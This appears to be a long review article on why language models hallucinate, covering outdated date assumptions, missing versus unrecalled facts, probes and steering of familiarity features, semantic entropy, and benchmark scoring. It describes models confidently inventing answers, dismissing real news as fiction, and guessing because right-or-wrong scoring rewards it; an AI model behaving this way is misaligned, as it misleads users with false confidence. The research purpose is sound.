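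Nothing in a model's weights tracks the current date. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that base models' choice of tense implies a current year fairly close to their cutoff, and Gemini 3 seems to have made a similar assumption even after Karpathy corrected it. Some doubt was reasonable, because people try to trick chatbots and a model without search can't verify a screenshot, but Gemini 3 had no evidence of forgery. It could have said that its data ended in 2024 and that it couldn't confirm anything later.

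Other users have described similar behaviour. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that the model attributed dates in 2025 to a fault in the user's system clock. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that when a newsletter writer asked the model to edit non-fiction about recent events, its reasoning treated the text as fiction set in 2025.

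The behaviour can persist when a model has access to current news. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, from February 2026, a user with search switched on asked Gemini 3 Pro who leads the US Department of War. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had described the 2026 search results as possible satire or an alternate reality. When asked about the most advanced language models, it called GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 fictional in its reasoning. The user says the final answers were nearly always reasonable.

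These are individual reports, mostly about one family of models, so they don't show how common the problem is. One reader of the February post wondered whether it was a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to manipulate a model. That is only a guess, but training a model to reject false claims could also make it reject true ones that it has no record of, because it can't reliably tell them apart without a source to check.

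## Missing knowledge and failed recall

A model can't have learned who won an election that took place after its training cutoff. When it gets an older fact wrong, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but failed to recall it for that question. For example, a model may correctly say where Oasis played its first gig but name the wrong band when asked who played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To tell missing knowledge from failed recall, researchers have to ask about the same fact in more than one way or look inside the model.

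### Rewording the question

For their rewording experiment, Kim and colleagues prepared 30 paraphrases of each question they took from SimpleQA and TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. They combined these with three or four instructions and five settings for how the model picks tokens, so a single question can get 450 or more attempts.

A question that the model first gets wrong counts as a semantic illusion if any other attempt is correct. If no attempt is correct, the question counts as a confabulation when none of the attempts expresses doubt, and as "expressed uncertainty" when at least one does.

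About ten paraphrases are enough for fairly stable labels. Labels based on ten agreed well with labels based on all 30 (Cohen's kappa of about 0.8). The settings for picking tokens had little effect on the labels. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text under different settings only 34 per cent of the time, but the labels agreed 85 per cent of the time.

Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on the knowledge that their test cannot reach. This limit is too low because it leaves out the questions labelled "expressed uncertainty", which the models also never answered correctly. Under instructions that invited doubt, including them would raise the limit from 4 to 36 per cent of the questions that the models first got wrong.

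Some of these cases could also be lucky guesses, since a question counts as a semantic illusion even if the model answers it correctly only once in hundreds of attempts. But guessing probably doesn't explain most of them. Gemma 3 12B answered the median semantic illusion correctly on 17 per cent of the paraphrases, and Llama on 13 per cent, which would be a high success rate for guessing names or dates.

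### What rewording cannot separate

The test is much less useful for explaining why an answer stays wrong. Llama 2 7B named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of PSG in 2026. If it gave his name however the question was worded, Kim and colleagues' test would label the answer a confabulation. The answer would count as stale recall under the dated record of office-holders that Elbadry and colleagues used, because Tuchel did once coach the club. If the model instead invented a coach and repeated the name every time, the test would still label the answer a confabulation, and only the record would distinguish the invented name from the outdated one.

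The confabulation label doesn't prove that the model lacks the newer fact, either. Kim and colleagues don't allow hints in their paraphrases, and a date can be a hint. In the *ViAdminShift* study of Vietnam's administrative reform, some models gave an old name when the prompt had no date and the new name when it had one. If they also gave the old name for every undated paraphrase, the test would label the answer a confabulation even though the weights held the new name.

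Rewording a question can show that a model holds a fact, if the correct answer wasn't a guess, but it can't prove that a fact is missing.

### Facts that models store but fail to recall

A more direct way to check whether a model has stored a fact is to give it the text it probably learned the fact from. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*, did this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia that don't change over time. In one task, the model received the passage leading up to the fact, usually about 100 words, and had to continue it. In another, a question replaced the last sentence of the passage. In both of these tasks, the models had to answer without reasoning first, so that they would reproduce the fact rather than work it out.

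The researchers also asked four questions about each fact without the passage. Two asked for the item that came later in the source text, and two reversed the direction, as in the Oasis example. Each model answered every question eight times. If $c_q$ responses to question $q$ were correct and $i_q$ were incorrect, the score is

$g(q) = \dfrac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$

A model "encodes" a fact if $g(q)$ is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks with the passage. It "knows" the fact if $g(q)$ is above 0.5 on all four questions without the passage. A fact that the model encodes but doesn't know is a recall failure.

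The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent. Even with reasoning they failed on 11 to 12 per cent. For GPT-5.2, more than 70 per cent of the failures that remained with reasoning concerned facts it had encoded.

Missing knowledge was much more common in small models. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to encode 85 per cent of the facts, compared with 23 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter version. Recall failures made up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

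Obscurity affected recall more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent from the least-read fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6 per cent of the encoded facts in the first group but only 63.3 per cent in the second. Some of a large model's errors on rare facts therefore look like gaps in its knowledge but are failures of recall.

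The definitions may make the difference between storage and recall look larger. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. The passage could also help the model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess from the context. The strict definition of knowing doesn't fully explain the difference, however. On direct questions alone, GPT-5 recalled only 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded, and on reversed questions it recalled 74 per cent.

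When the test offered four possible answers, the models no longer had trouble with reversed questions, and most did slightly better on them than on direct ones. This suggests that they had learned the connection between the two items in both directions but could produce the answer more easily in one.

In models designed for reasoning, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but not recalled directly, and at most 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. One plausible reason is that writing down related facts gives the model a context more like the text it learned from. This also helps explain why reasoning can improve answers about old facts without making a model more honest about new Minecraft items, which are not encoded in its weights.

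Calderon and colleagues compared wording close to the source text with more natural wording and found no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result, because Calderon and colleagues tested whether one style works better overall, while Kim and colleagues counted a question as a semantic illusion if any single paraphrase led to a correct answer. A model can score equally well with both styles but answer different questions correctly with each. Kim and colleagues' paraphrases also did not make the correct answer more probable on average. Rewording is a useful test of recall, but there may be no style of wording that reliably improves it.

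The 95 to 98 per cent figure applies to facts from Wikipedia, which most developers include in their training data. It is weak evidence of how many facts models have stored about, for example, a 1963 court case in Arkansas, so it can't be used to determine what share of GPT-5's errors on AA-Omniscience were failures of recall.

### Correct answers that never come out

A model may be unable to produce some of the facts it has stored, however often it tries. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts concerning spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they collected 1,000 sampled answers, plus the answer the model gave when it always picked the most probable token. They added the correct answer if it was missing.

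They then measured how well the model could rank these answers. For a method that gives each answer $a$ a score $S(a)$, its knowledge score on a question is

$K = \dfrac{\text{pairs in which } S(\text{correct}) > S(\text{wrong})}{\text{all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer}}$

A score of 1 means every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. The researchers calculated $K$ from the model's output in three ways, using the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer true. They also used a linear probe, which scored each answer from the model's internal activations. If the probe ranks answers better than all three output measures, the model has what they call hidden knowledge.

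One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent and "Volvo" 1 per cent. The list had two correct and four wrong answers, which made eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by probability put the correct one higher in three pairs, asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

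A single example proves little, and in this one the question contains the word "Volvo", so a probe could do well by giving higher scores to answers that share a word with the question. The averages are better evidence, because the probe scored higher than every output measure for all three models and all four types of fact. It beat the best output measure by 40 per cent on average, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

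For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Kim and colleagues' test could easily label such a question a confabulation. This is a reason to treat persistent errors as an upper limit on missing knowledge.

The researchers had trained the probe on answers labelled as correct or incorrect, and they included the correct answer among those it scored. The model has neither advantage when it answers, and recognising an answer is easier than producing it. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest from the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. When the researchers added the missing correct answers to the samples, accuracy rose to 32 per cent. Much of the hidden knowledge therefore couldn't improve accuracy, because the models never produced the right answer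 in their samples.

These results all come from fairly small models. Gekhman and colleagues did not test larger ones because of the cost, so the size of the gap in current chatbots is unknown.

### When context or a strong association wins

A model can also get a question wrong after repeatedly answering it correctly. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) took questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts and put them in a different context. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 4 to 24 per cent of the answers became wrong.

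The rates were highest when the prompt already contained three wrong answers to other questions. But even a prompt with an instruction to give entirely factual and precise answers, and one example, caused errors on 4 to 12 per cent of the questions. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when given this prompt.

The researchers next added an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected 9 to 51 per cent of the errors on questions that the models had reliably answered before, but at most 3.2 per cent of the questions that a model had got wrong in all six original attempts. This is good evidence that the two groups differ, but not that the instruction is especially effective. The researchers had chosen the first group because the models usually got those questions right, so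 many kinds of change might have brought the right answer back.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested this differently, by adjusting the models' activations in a direction associated with correct answers. This reduced errors by up to 22 per cent on facts the models had learned, but helped with less than 8 per cent of the errors on facts they had not. They also found that models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they have learned the right one. These errors were more consistent across prompts than other hallucinations, so a confident or consistent wrong answer doesn't reliably show that the model lacks the right one.

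One cause may be a strong association that points to the wrong answer. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, studied this with a test called TrapQA, with search and all other tools switched off. The first part, ScientistQA, describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. The model has to choose between them. Separate questions check whether it knows the relevant facts about each person.

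Across eight combinations of models and reasoning settings, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent on the version that gave only the two names as options. For many of the errors, the model had answered the separate questions correctly, so it had the facts it needed but didn't apply them when comparing the two people.

The second part has 500 questions about everyday choices. One might ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash just down the road. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the short distance suggests walking. Among the versions tested, Gemini got 3.6 per cent of the questions wrong, GPT 8.8 per cent, Claude 16.2 per cent and DeepSeek 36.4 per cent. These errors can't come from outdated data, since the prompt contains the details that decide the answer and the rest is common knowledge.

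Hu and colleagues attribute both results to frequency. If one candidate or action appears more often with similar wording in the training data, the model tends to choose it even when the prompt rules it out. Their mathematical version of this explanation assumes that, once the prompt has presented the two candidates, its other details do not change which one the model favours. The proof relies mainly on this assumption, which can't be literally true of the best models, because they usually did take the decisive detail into account. Frequency is a plausible cause of the remaining errors, but the high scores show that models can often overcome it.

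### Tracing errors to the training data

None of these tests can show where a wrong answer came from. If a model answers that Edison alone invented the light bulb, its training data may contain that claim, and the only way to find out is to search the data.

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, did this for selected errors from 14 models. Their test has 10,923 prompts for nine tasks, such as writing code, finding scientific references and describing a meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, whose lifetimes did not overlap. Software splits each response into separate claims and checks them against a suitable source. The researchers then searched large collections of training text and sorted errors into three types:

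| Type | What the training data contain |
|---|---|
| A | The correct fact, which the model still got wrong |
| B | A false statement, or a true one that the model took out of context |
| C | Neither the correct fact nor the false one |

The mix of error types differed by subject. When models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the correct one was often in the data, which makes the error Type A. When they wrote programs that relied on nonexistent software packages, the package names often appeared in the data exactly as the models gave them, so those errors are Type B.

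The package names are the best evidence here for learned falsehoods, but not every Type B error is a learned falsehood. For instance, a programmer may give a private file a name that no public package has. A model that treats this name as a public package has taken it out of context, but the original program contained nothing false. The user's code still fails, but the training data doesn't need correcting, as it would if it contained a false claim about Edison.

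The types can also overlap. Training data about the light bulb probably include both the popular story and more careful histories that credit other inventors, so an error about who invented it could be Type A or Type B. An answer that names a team's former coach could also be either type if the data name both the old coach and the new one, although that answer was once true.

An error can be Type A even if the model never learned the correct fact. A senator's college may appear in a few training documents without the model learning it, in which case the error comes from missing knowledge rather than failed recall. Rewording the questions could help separate the two, but Kim and colleagues' review of earlier research lists *HALoGEN* among the papers that didn't test this.

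OpenAI has not released the training data for GPT-4, one of the models in the study, so a search of public text can show only what it might have learned. Even with a fully open model, finding a false statement in the training data doesn't prove that it caused the error, because the model could have produced the same package name independently. Still, an error that appears word for word in the training data is hard to call a clear case of fabrication, and newer data won't necessarily remove it.

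### Semantic entropy and consistent errors

Most users have no access to training data, so a popular alternative is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measure called semantic entropy. It first groups the answers by meaning, so that "Jane Austen" and "The author was Jane Austen" count as the same answer. Another language model can do the grouping by checking whether two answers imply each other. The measure then applies the entropy formula to the groups, using each group's share of the probability instead of a token's.

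In the simplest version, a group's share is the proportion of answers that fall in it. If a model answers the question about sotorasib's target ten times, giving G12C seven times and G12D three times, the entropy is about 0.61. If all ten answers had the same meaning, it would be 0.

Semantic entropy improves on ordinary token probabilities mainly by grouping answers by meaning. Token probabilities can make a model look uncertain when it is only choosing between two ways of saying the same thing. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than token-level measures of confidence. It also works without retraining the model.

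If a model repeats the same wrong answer every time, such as an outdated name or a popular myth, the entropy is 0, just as it is for a correct answer repeated every time. Farquhar and colleagues do not claim to detect such consistent errors, but the medical review describes consistent answers as more trustworthy and recommends the method as a safety check. A model that had learned an old drug dose could pass that check by giving the same dose every time.

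High entropy doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, either. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes conflicting answers as a sign that a model has no stable belief, and links them to questions beyond its knowledge. In Kim and colleagues' data, however, a model that first got a question wrong usually got it right on at least one other attempt. Semantic entropy can indicate that an answer is unreliable, but not whether the model lacks the fact or failed to recall it.

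### Which errors existing methods detect and correct

Kim and colleagues also tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on the questions they had labelled. The methods received only the original question, not the paraphrases or the labels. The table gives average results for methods that rely on signs of uncertainty. "Missed" is the share of wrong answers that a method failed to flag, and "corrected" is the share of flagged errors that it fixed.

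| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, answer-only instructions | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Missed, with an invitation to admit doubt | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Corrected, answer-only instructions | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| Corrected, with an invitation to admit doubt | 2% | 30% | 0.4% |

Methods meant to detect hallucinations worked best on questions where the models had expressed doubt, which a user could have noticed without help. They missed half of the confabulations that remained after the models were allowed to say "I don't know". Detection rates varied widely between methods, so the small differences mean little, but the difference in correction is much clearer.

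That difference follows partly from how the labels are defined. A semantic illusion is a question the model sometimes gets right, so almost any change to its output has some chance of fixing the answer. Kim and colleagues reply that the difference also appeared with methods that don't use rewording, such as altering the model's internal calculations. So the labels do predict which errors will be easy to fix, but perhaps only because the other questions are harder for the model.

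Methods based on the wording of an answer were best at finding expressed doubt and worst at finding confabulations, which do not express doubt. Methods that used the model's internal activations did better on confabulations than on semantic illusions. But only the methods that added outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20 per cent. They corrected semantic illusions more often, probably because the added information did not always include the missing fact.

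Researchers often don't check which kind of error they are dealing with. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 first authors who had published on hallucination. Of these, 23 said that hallucination should be kept separate from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

Researchers also rarely checked for failed recall. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on hallucination in text from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and followed up 31 that treated hallucination as a factual error and considered how it relates to uncertainty. Of the 91 papers, 15 per cent concluded that models needed outside knowledge or retraining. Most of these (11 per cent of the 91) had never tested whether rewording the question removed the errors.

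## Why a model answers when it could say it does not know

A model that never learned a fact, or can't recall it, could still reply that it doesn't know. Base models rarely do, but the OLMo 2 models declined about half of van Adrichem and colleagues' questions after further training as assistants, so developers can evidently teach a model to abstain. Many assistants still invent answers, partly because of how a model registers that a name is unfamiliar and partly because of what its training and testing reward.

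### Signals of a familiar name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked inside Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, for signs that a name was familiar. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

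The researchers then examined the activations at the last token of each name. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few building blocks from a large stock:

$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $b$ is a constant, $d_j$ is the direction of building block $j$, and $a_j(x)$, which is usually zero, measures how active that block is. Each building block is called a feature.

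For each feature, Ferrando and colleagues subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. They kept the features that best separated the two groups across all four subjects. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to "Michael Joordan", "Turquoise Submarine" and a film called *20 Angry Men*.

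The researchers also tried the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff. The unknown-name features were active more often on these titles, and the known-name features less often. The models apparently process the title of a new song much like that of an invented one. This fits Şenol and colleagues' finding that the models that invent recent news are mostly the same ones that invent details about fictitious institutes.

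### Turning the signal up and down

To find out whether these features affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations, a technique called steering:

$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, d_j$

They did this to the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it refuse almost every time. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and changing the weights so that the model could no longer write to the unknown-name direction reduced them greatly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

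The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-name feature. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, it refused to answer a question about a famous player.

The features also seem to affect recall. A model uses components called attention heads to move information between tokens, and some of these heads retrieve facts about a name. They attended less to unknown names than to known ones, and strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names.

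The autoencoder was trained on the base model, yet its features affected whether the assistant refused to answer. Ferrando and colleagues infer that training as an assistant repurposed a signal the base model already had.

### When the name is familiar but the fact is not

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) summarises related research that traced computations inside other models and found "known answer" features that can produce hallucinations when they misfire.

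In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, features that promote "I can't answer" are active by default when the prompt is formatted as a user's question to an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default. If the name is familiar, other features suppress it and the model answers. For example, the model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about an unknown Michael Batkin, it apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him. When the prompt is just the start of a sentence about Batkin, with no user or assistant, the model continues it with "Pickleball".

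Artificially activating the known-answer features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess. Suppressing the same features in the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model express uncertainty.

This arrangement can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the known-answer features, although the model didn't have a correct title. Suppressing those features strongly enough made it refuse. When asked for a paper by a less famous researcher, it said it couldn't name one with confidence.

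This account is incomplete. Activating the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse to name Michael Jordan's sport, and most of the changes that worked were much stronger than the features' normal activity.

Brzezinka found the same gap between recognizing names and recalling facts in Bielik, a family of Polish models. He asked four versions, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. In every version, a linear probe separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99 to 1.00). But under strict grading, the four versions, from smallest to largest, gave consistently correct answers about only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes. With a more lenient grader, which tolerated omissions and answers cut short by the length limit, the counts rose to 6, 16, 24 and 33.

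Many of the errors were false details about the right person, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The smallest model had evidently been trained on his name often enough to recognise it, but had not reliably learned the facts of his career.

The Bielik models also almost never abstained. Of 2,520 answers, 1,680 of them about obscure or invented athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged. The prompt asked for one sentence saying who the person was and did not mention that the model could decline. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that inviting the models to admit doubt might have changed this. Even so, a signal that an outside observer can read almost perfectly had practically no effect on what the models wrote.

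### How strong the evidence for these features is

Steering shows that a feature can change an answer, but not that the model normally relies on it. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested this reliance by repeating the work on Gemma 2 2B with more natural settings.

Che and Li reproduced the main findings. Both features still distinguished known from unknown names, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.75, and strong steering raised abstention on unknown names from 33 to 79 per cent. But it pushed the unknown-name feature far beyond any value it had reached without steering. When they set the feature to a high but natural value, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

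They also matched 148 questions about unknown names with similar questions about known ones. The model abstained 28 percentage points more often on the unknown names. Copying the unknown-name feature's value into the matching question about a known name reproduced only 12 per cent of this difference. Copying the value in the other direction removed 7 per cent, and neither result was clearly different from zero.

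Che and Li got better results with a broader signal, the average difference between the activations for known and unknown names, which can combine many features. In Gemma, removing this difference eliminated 61 per cent of the gap in abstention, but adding it to questions about known names reproduced only 27 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing it eliminated only 7 per cent, while adding it reproduced 89 per cent.

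Familiarity therefore seems to influence whether these models abstain, but through several mechanisms rather than one. The low figures could also understate familiarity's role, because later layers may compensate when researchers change a single point in the network.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap between detecting an unknown name and acting on it. A probe perfectly distinguished questions about real things from questions about invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. But shifting Gemma 2 2B's activations along one direction that separated the two groups made the model refuse less often and invent more.

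They also report that the directions for detection and refusal are nearly perpendicular, both before and after training as an assistant. As with Elbadry and colleagues' probes, this is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between the directions doesn't predict whether steering will work. The forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* describes a similar separation in Llama 3.1 8B between the model's representation of whether a question has an answer and its tendency to abstain.

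Another experiment, in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), produced a much stronger effect. Pushing the activations for obscure and invented names towards "familiar" cut the refusal rate from 73 per cent to zero. The model made up fluent biographies instead, and all its answers were coherent. Pushing the activations for famous names the other way raised refusals from 24 to 100 per cent. This confirms that artificial changes to familiarity can control whether the model makes things up, but Che and Li's objection applies here too unless the changes stay within the natural range.

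### Why a test can reward guessing

A developer can train a model to say it does not know when there are signs that a subject is unfamiliar to it, but may have little reason to do so if such answers lower the model's test scores. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is why models still invent answers after the later stages of training, whatever errors the base model started with.

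Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 40 per cent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.4 points on average and abstaining earns none. Even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that sometimes answers "I don't know".

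Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine scored answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than a plausible answer that contains hallucinations.

They propose that each question state a confidence threshold $t$. A correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the average score for answering is

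$p - (1-p)\,\dfrac{t}{1-t} = \dfrac{p-t}{1-t}$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering is worthwhile only above the threshold.

With a threshold of 75 per cent, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile above about 67 per cent confidence.) A model that is 40 per cent sure would average $0.4 - 0.6 \times 3 = -1.4$ points by answering, so it should abstain.

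| Threshold | Points lost for an error | Average score if 40% sure | Average score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Some exams for people deduct marks for wrong answers. India's JEE, an entrance exam for engineering courses, does this, and the American SAT used to.

### Objections to changing the scores

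Some tests already penalise errors, including AA-Omniscience, whose main score is equivalent to a 50 per cent confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few specialised tests can't outweigh the many prominent ones that reward guessing. They want to change how established tests are scored, including SWE-bench, which measures how well models fix software.

Any penalty for wrong answers is also somewhat arbitrary, because a wrong drug dose does more harm than the wrong film director's name and a test can't anticipate every use. Kalai and colleagues accept this, which is why they want the confidence threshold for answering stated in the instructions. A good model could then answer more freely at a threshold of 50 per cent than at 90. If the penalty weren't stated, whether a model that often declines to answer scored higher than one that rarely does could depend on the penalty's size.

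The scheme is harder to apply to long answers. A biography might contain 30 true statements and one false one, and a model can hedge or leave out a doubtful detail instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues call their division of answers into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", but consider it better than using only correct and incorrect.

A more serious problem is that the scheme assumes the model can estimate its chance of being right. Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident in answers that are right only 40 per cent of the time. At the 75 per cent threshold it would keep answering and lose an average of 1.4 points per answer. This case is realistic, because Wei and colleagues found that models consistently overstated their confidence on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues propose checking whether a model's accuracy and errors change appropriately as the threshold changes,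 but leave open whether existing models would pass.

The argument also doesn't show how much developers train models to score well on tests. It proves only that guessing maximises a model's score under right-or-wrong scoring, and the survey of ten tests shows only that such scoring is common. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than o4-mini while right-or-wrong scoring was still the norm, so developers can evidently resist the incentive. Changing the scoring would probably help, but it is unlikely to be enough on its own.

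### Teaching new facts can teach guessing

Training can also encourage a model to make things up, even when no test is involved. After the first stage of training, developers usually fine-tune a model on example questions and answers. If an answer contains a fact that the model never learned, the example trains it to give specific answers that it lacks the knowledge to support.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model, then tested the model on closed-book questions. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than examples consistent with what it already knew. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly. Kalai and colleagues add that the hallucination rate can fall at first and rise only later.

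One explanation is that the model imitates its training examples. Kang and colleagues, as summarised in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions the way unfamiliar questions were answered in its training examples. If those examples always gave a confident name or date, the model will too.

According to the same summary, Sun and colleagues found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer also become more probable in unrelated contexts. The model might then give a newly learned name when asked about somebody else. This error would be a side effect of changing the weights rather than a learned habit of guessing. The damage to old knowledge when Zucchet and colleagues trained their model on new people was a similar side effect.

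With either effect, fine-tuning an old model on recent news could correct some of its outdated answers but also make it invent more answers on other subjects. The 2024 experiment doesn't show that this happens with every method of updating a model, but it is a good reason to test for invented answers on those other subjects after an update.

### Training a model to abstain, and what it costs

If models imitate how their training examples handle unfamiliar questions, developers can teach them to say "I don't know" by using it as the answer in those examples. Google took a similar approach with Gemma 2. According to the model's technical report, which Ferrando and colleagues cite, adding data that encourage refusals improved its factual accuracy scores. Meta described a comparable process for Llama 3.1.

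A more cautious model will also withhold some correct answers. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 40 per cent sure of each of 100 answers. If it abstains on all of them, it avoids 60 errors and withholds 40 correct answers. If it is 75 per cent sure of each, abstaining avoids 25 errors and withholds 75 correct answers, or three for every error avoided. That ratio equals the penalty $t/(1-t)$, so choosing a threshold means deciding how many correct answers to give up to avoid one error.

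A model that guesses wildly may lose only a few correct answers if it says more often that it does not know. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 49 percentage points fewer wrong answers than o4-mini and only 2 points fewer correct ones. If the whole difference came from declining to answer more often, the newer model lost about one correct answer for every 25 errors it avoided. But it may also have known more than o4-mini, in which case it lost more correct answers by declining than the 2-point drop suggests.

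Experiments that change a finished model while it is running show a similar trade-off. Galeone and colleagues combined their detection and refusal directions and tested the result on 60 questions about invented things. Gemma 2 2B refused 73 per cent of those with obviously made-up names. On questions with more plausible names, such as the Treaty of Valmora, refusals rose from 13 to 60 per cent. The model wrongly refused only 1.8 per cent of the real questions (one in 55). That rate is very low, but many of the real questions were as easy as naming the capital of France, and a model should rarely confuse such questions with ones about invented places.

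When a model is made to hedge answers that are likely to be wrong, a less accurate estimate of its uncertainty can make it hedge more when it is right. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) reports an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B that strengthened a direction in the model's activations associated with hedged wording whenever a detector flagged a likely hallucination. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects, the average expressed-uncertainty score was then 0.73 for wrong answers and 0.20 for right ones when the model's uncertainty was calculated directly. When the uncertainty was instead predicted from the model's activations at the end of the question, the score fell to 0.59 for wrong answers and rose to 0.39 for right ones.

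Randomly changing the activations whenever the detector raised a flag also reduced hallucinations compared with leaving the model alone. Some of the benefit may therefore come from changing the activations at all when an answer is doubtful, rather than from the hedging direction.

### Habit or limited self-knowledge

When a name is wholly unfamiliar to a model, making up an answer looks mostly like a habit that training could change. The Bielik models' activations separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but the models described the invented ones anyway. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B directly whether it was sure it knew a name, it favoured "yes" even for unknown names. In both cases the activations contained the relevant information, but the answers did not reflect it. A probe learns from labelled examples, so a researcher may be able to use this information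 more easily than the model can. Still, the large differences between commercial models suggest that training can greatly reduce invention.

Missing facts about familiar subjects are harder to detect. In an earlier Gemma model, the best feature Ferrando and colleagues found for predicting wrong answers had an AUROC of only 0.73. Brzezinka's probes for correct and incorrect answers about famous athletes reached 0.93 in the largest model, but the results were inconsistent across models and grading rules, and one probe scored below the threshold he set to rule out chance. Comparing several sampled answers worked better in some cases, with an AUROC of up to 0.87, but it takes five times as much computing.

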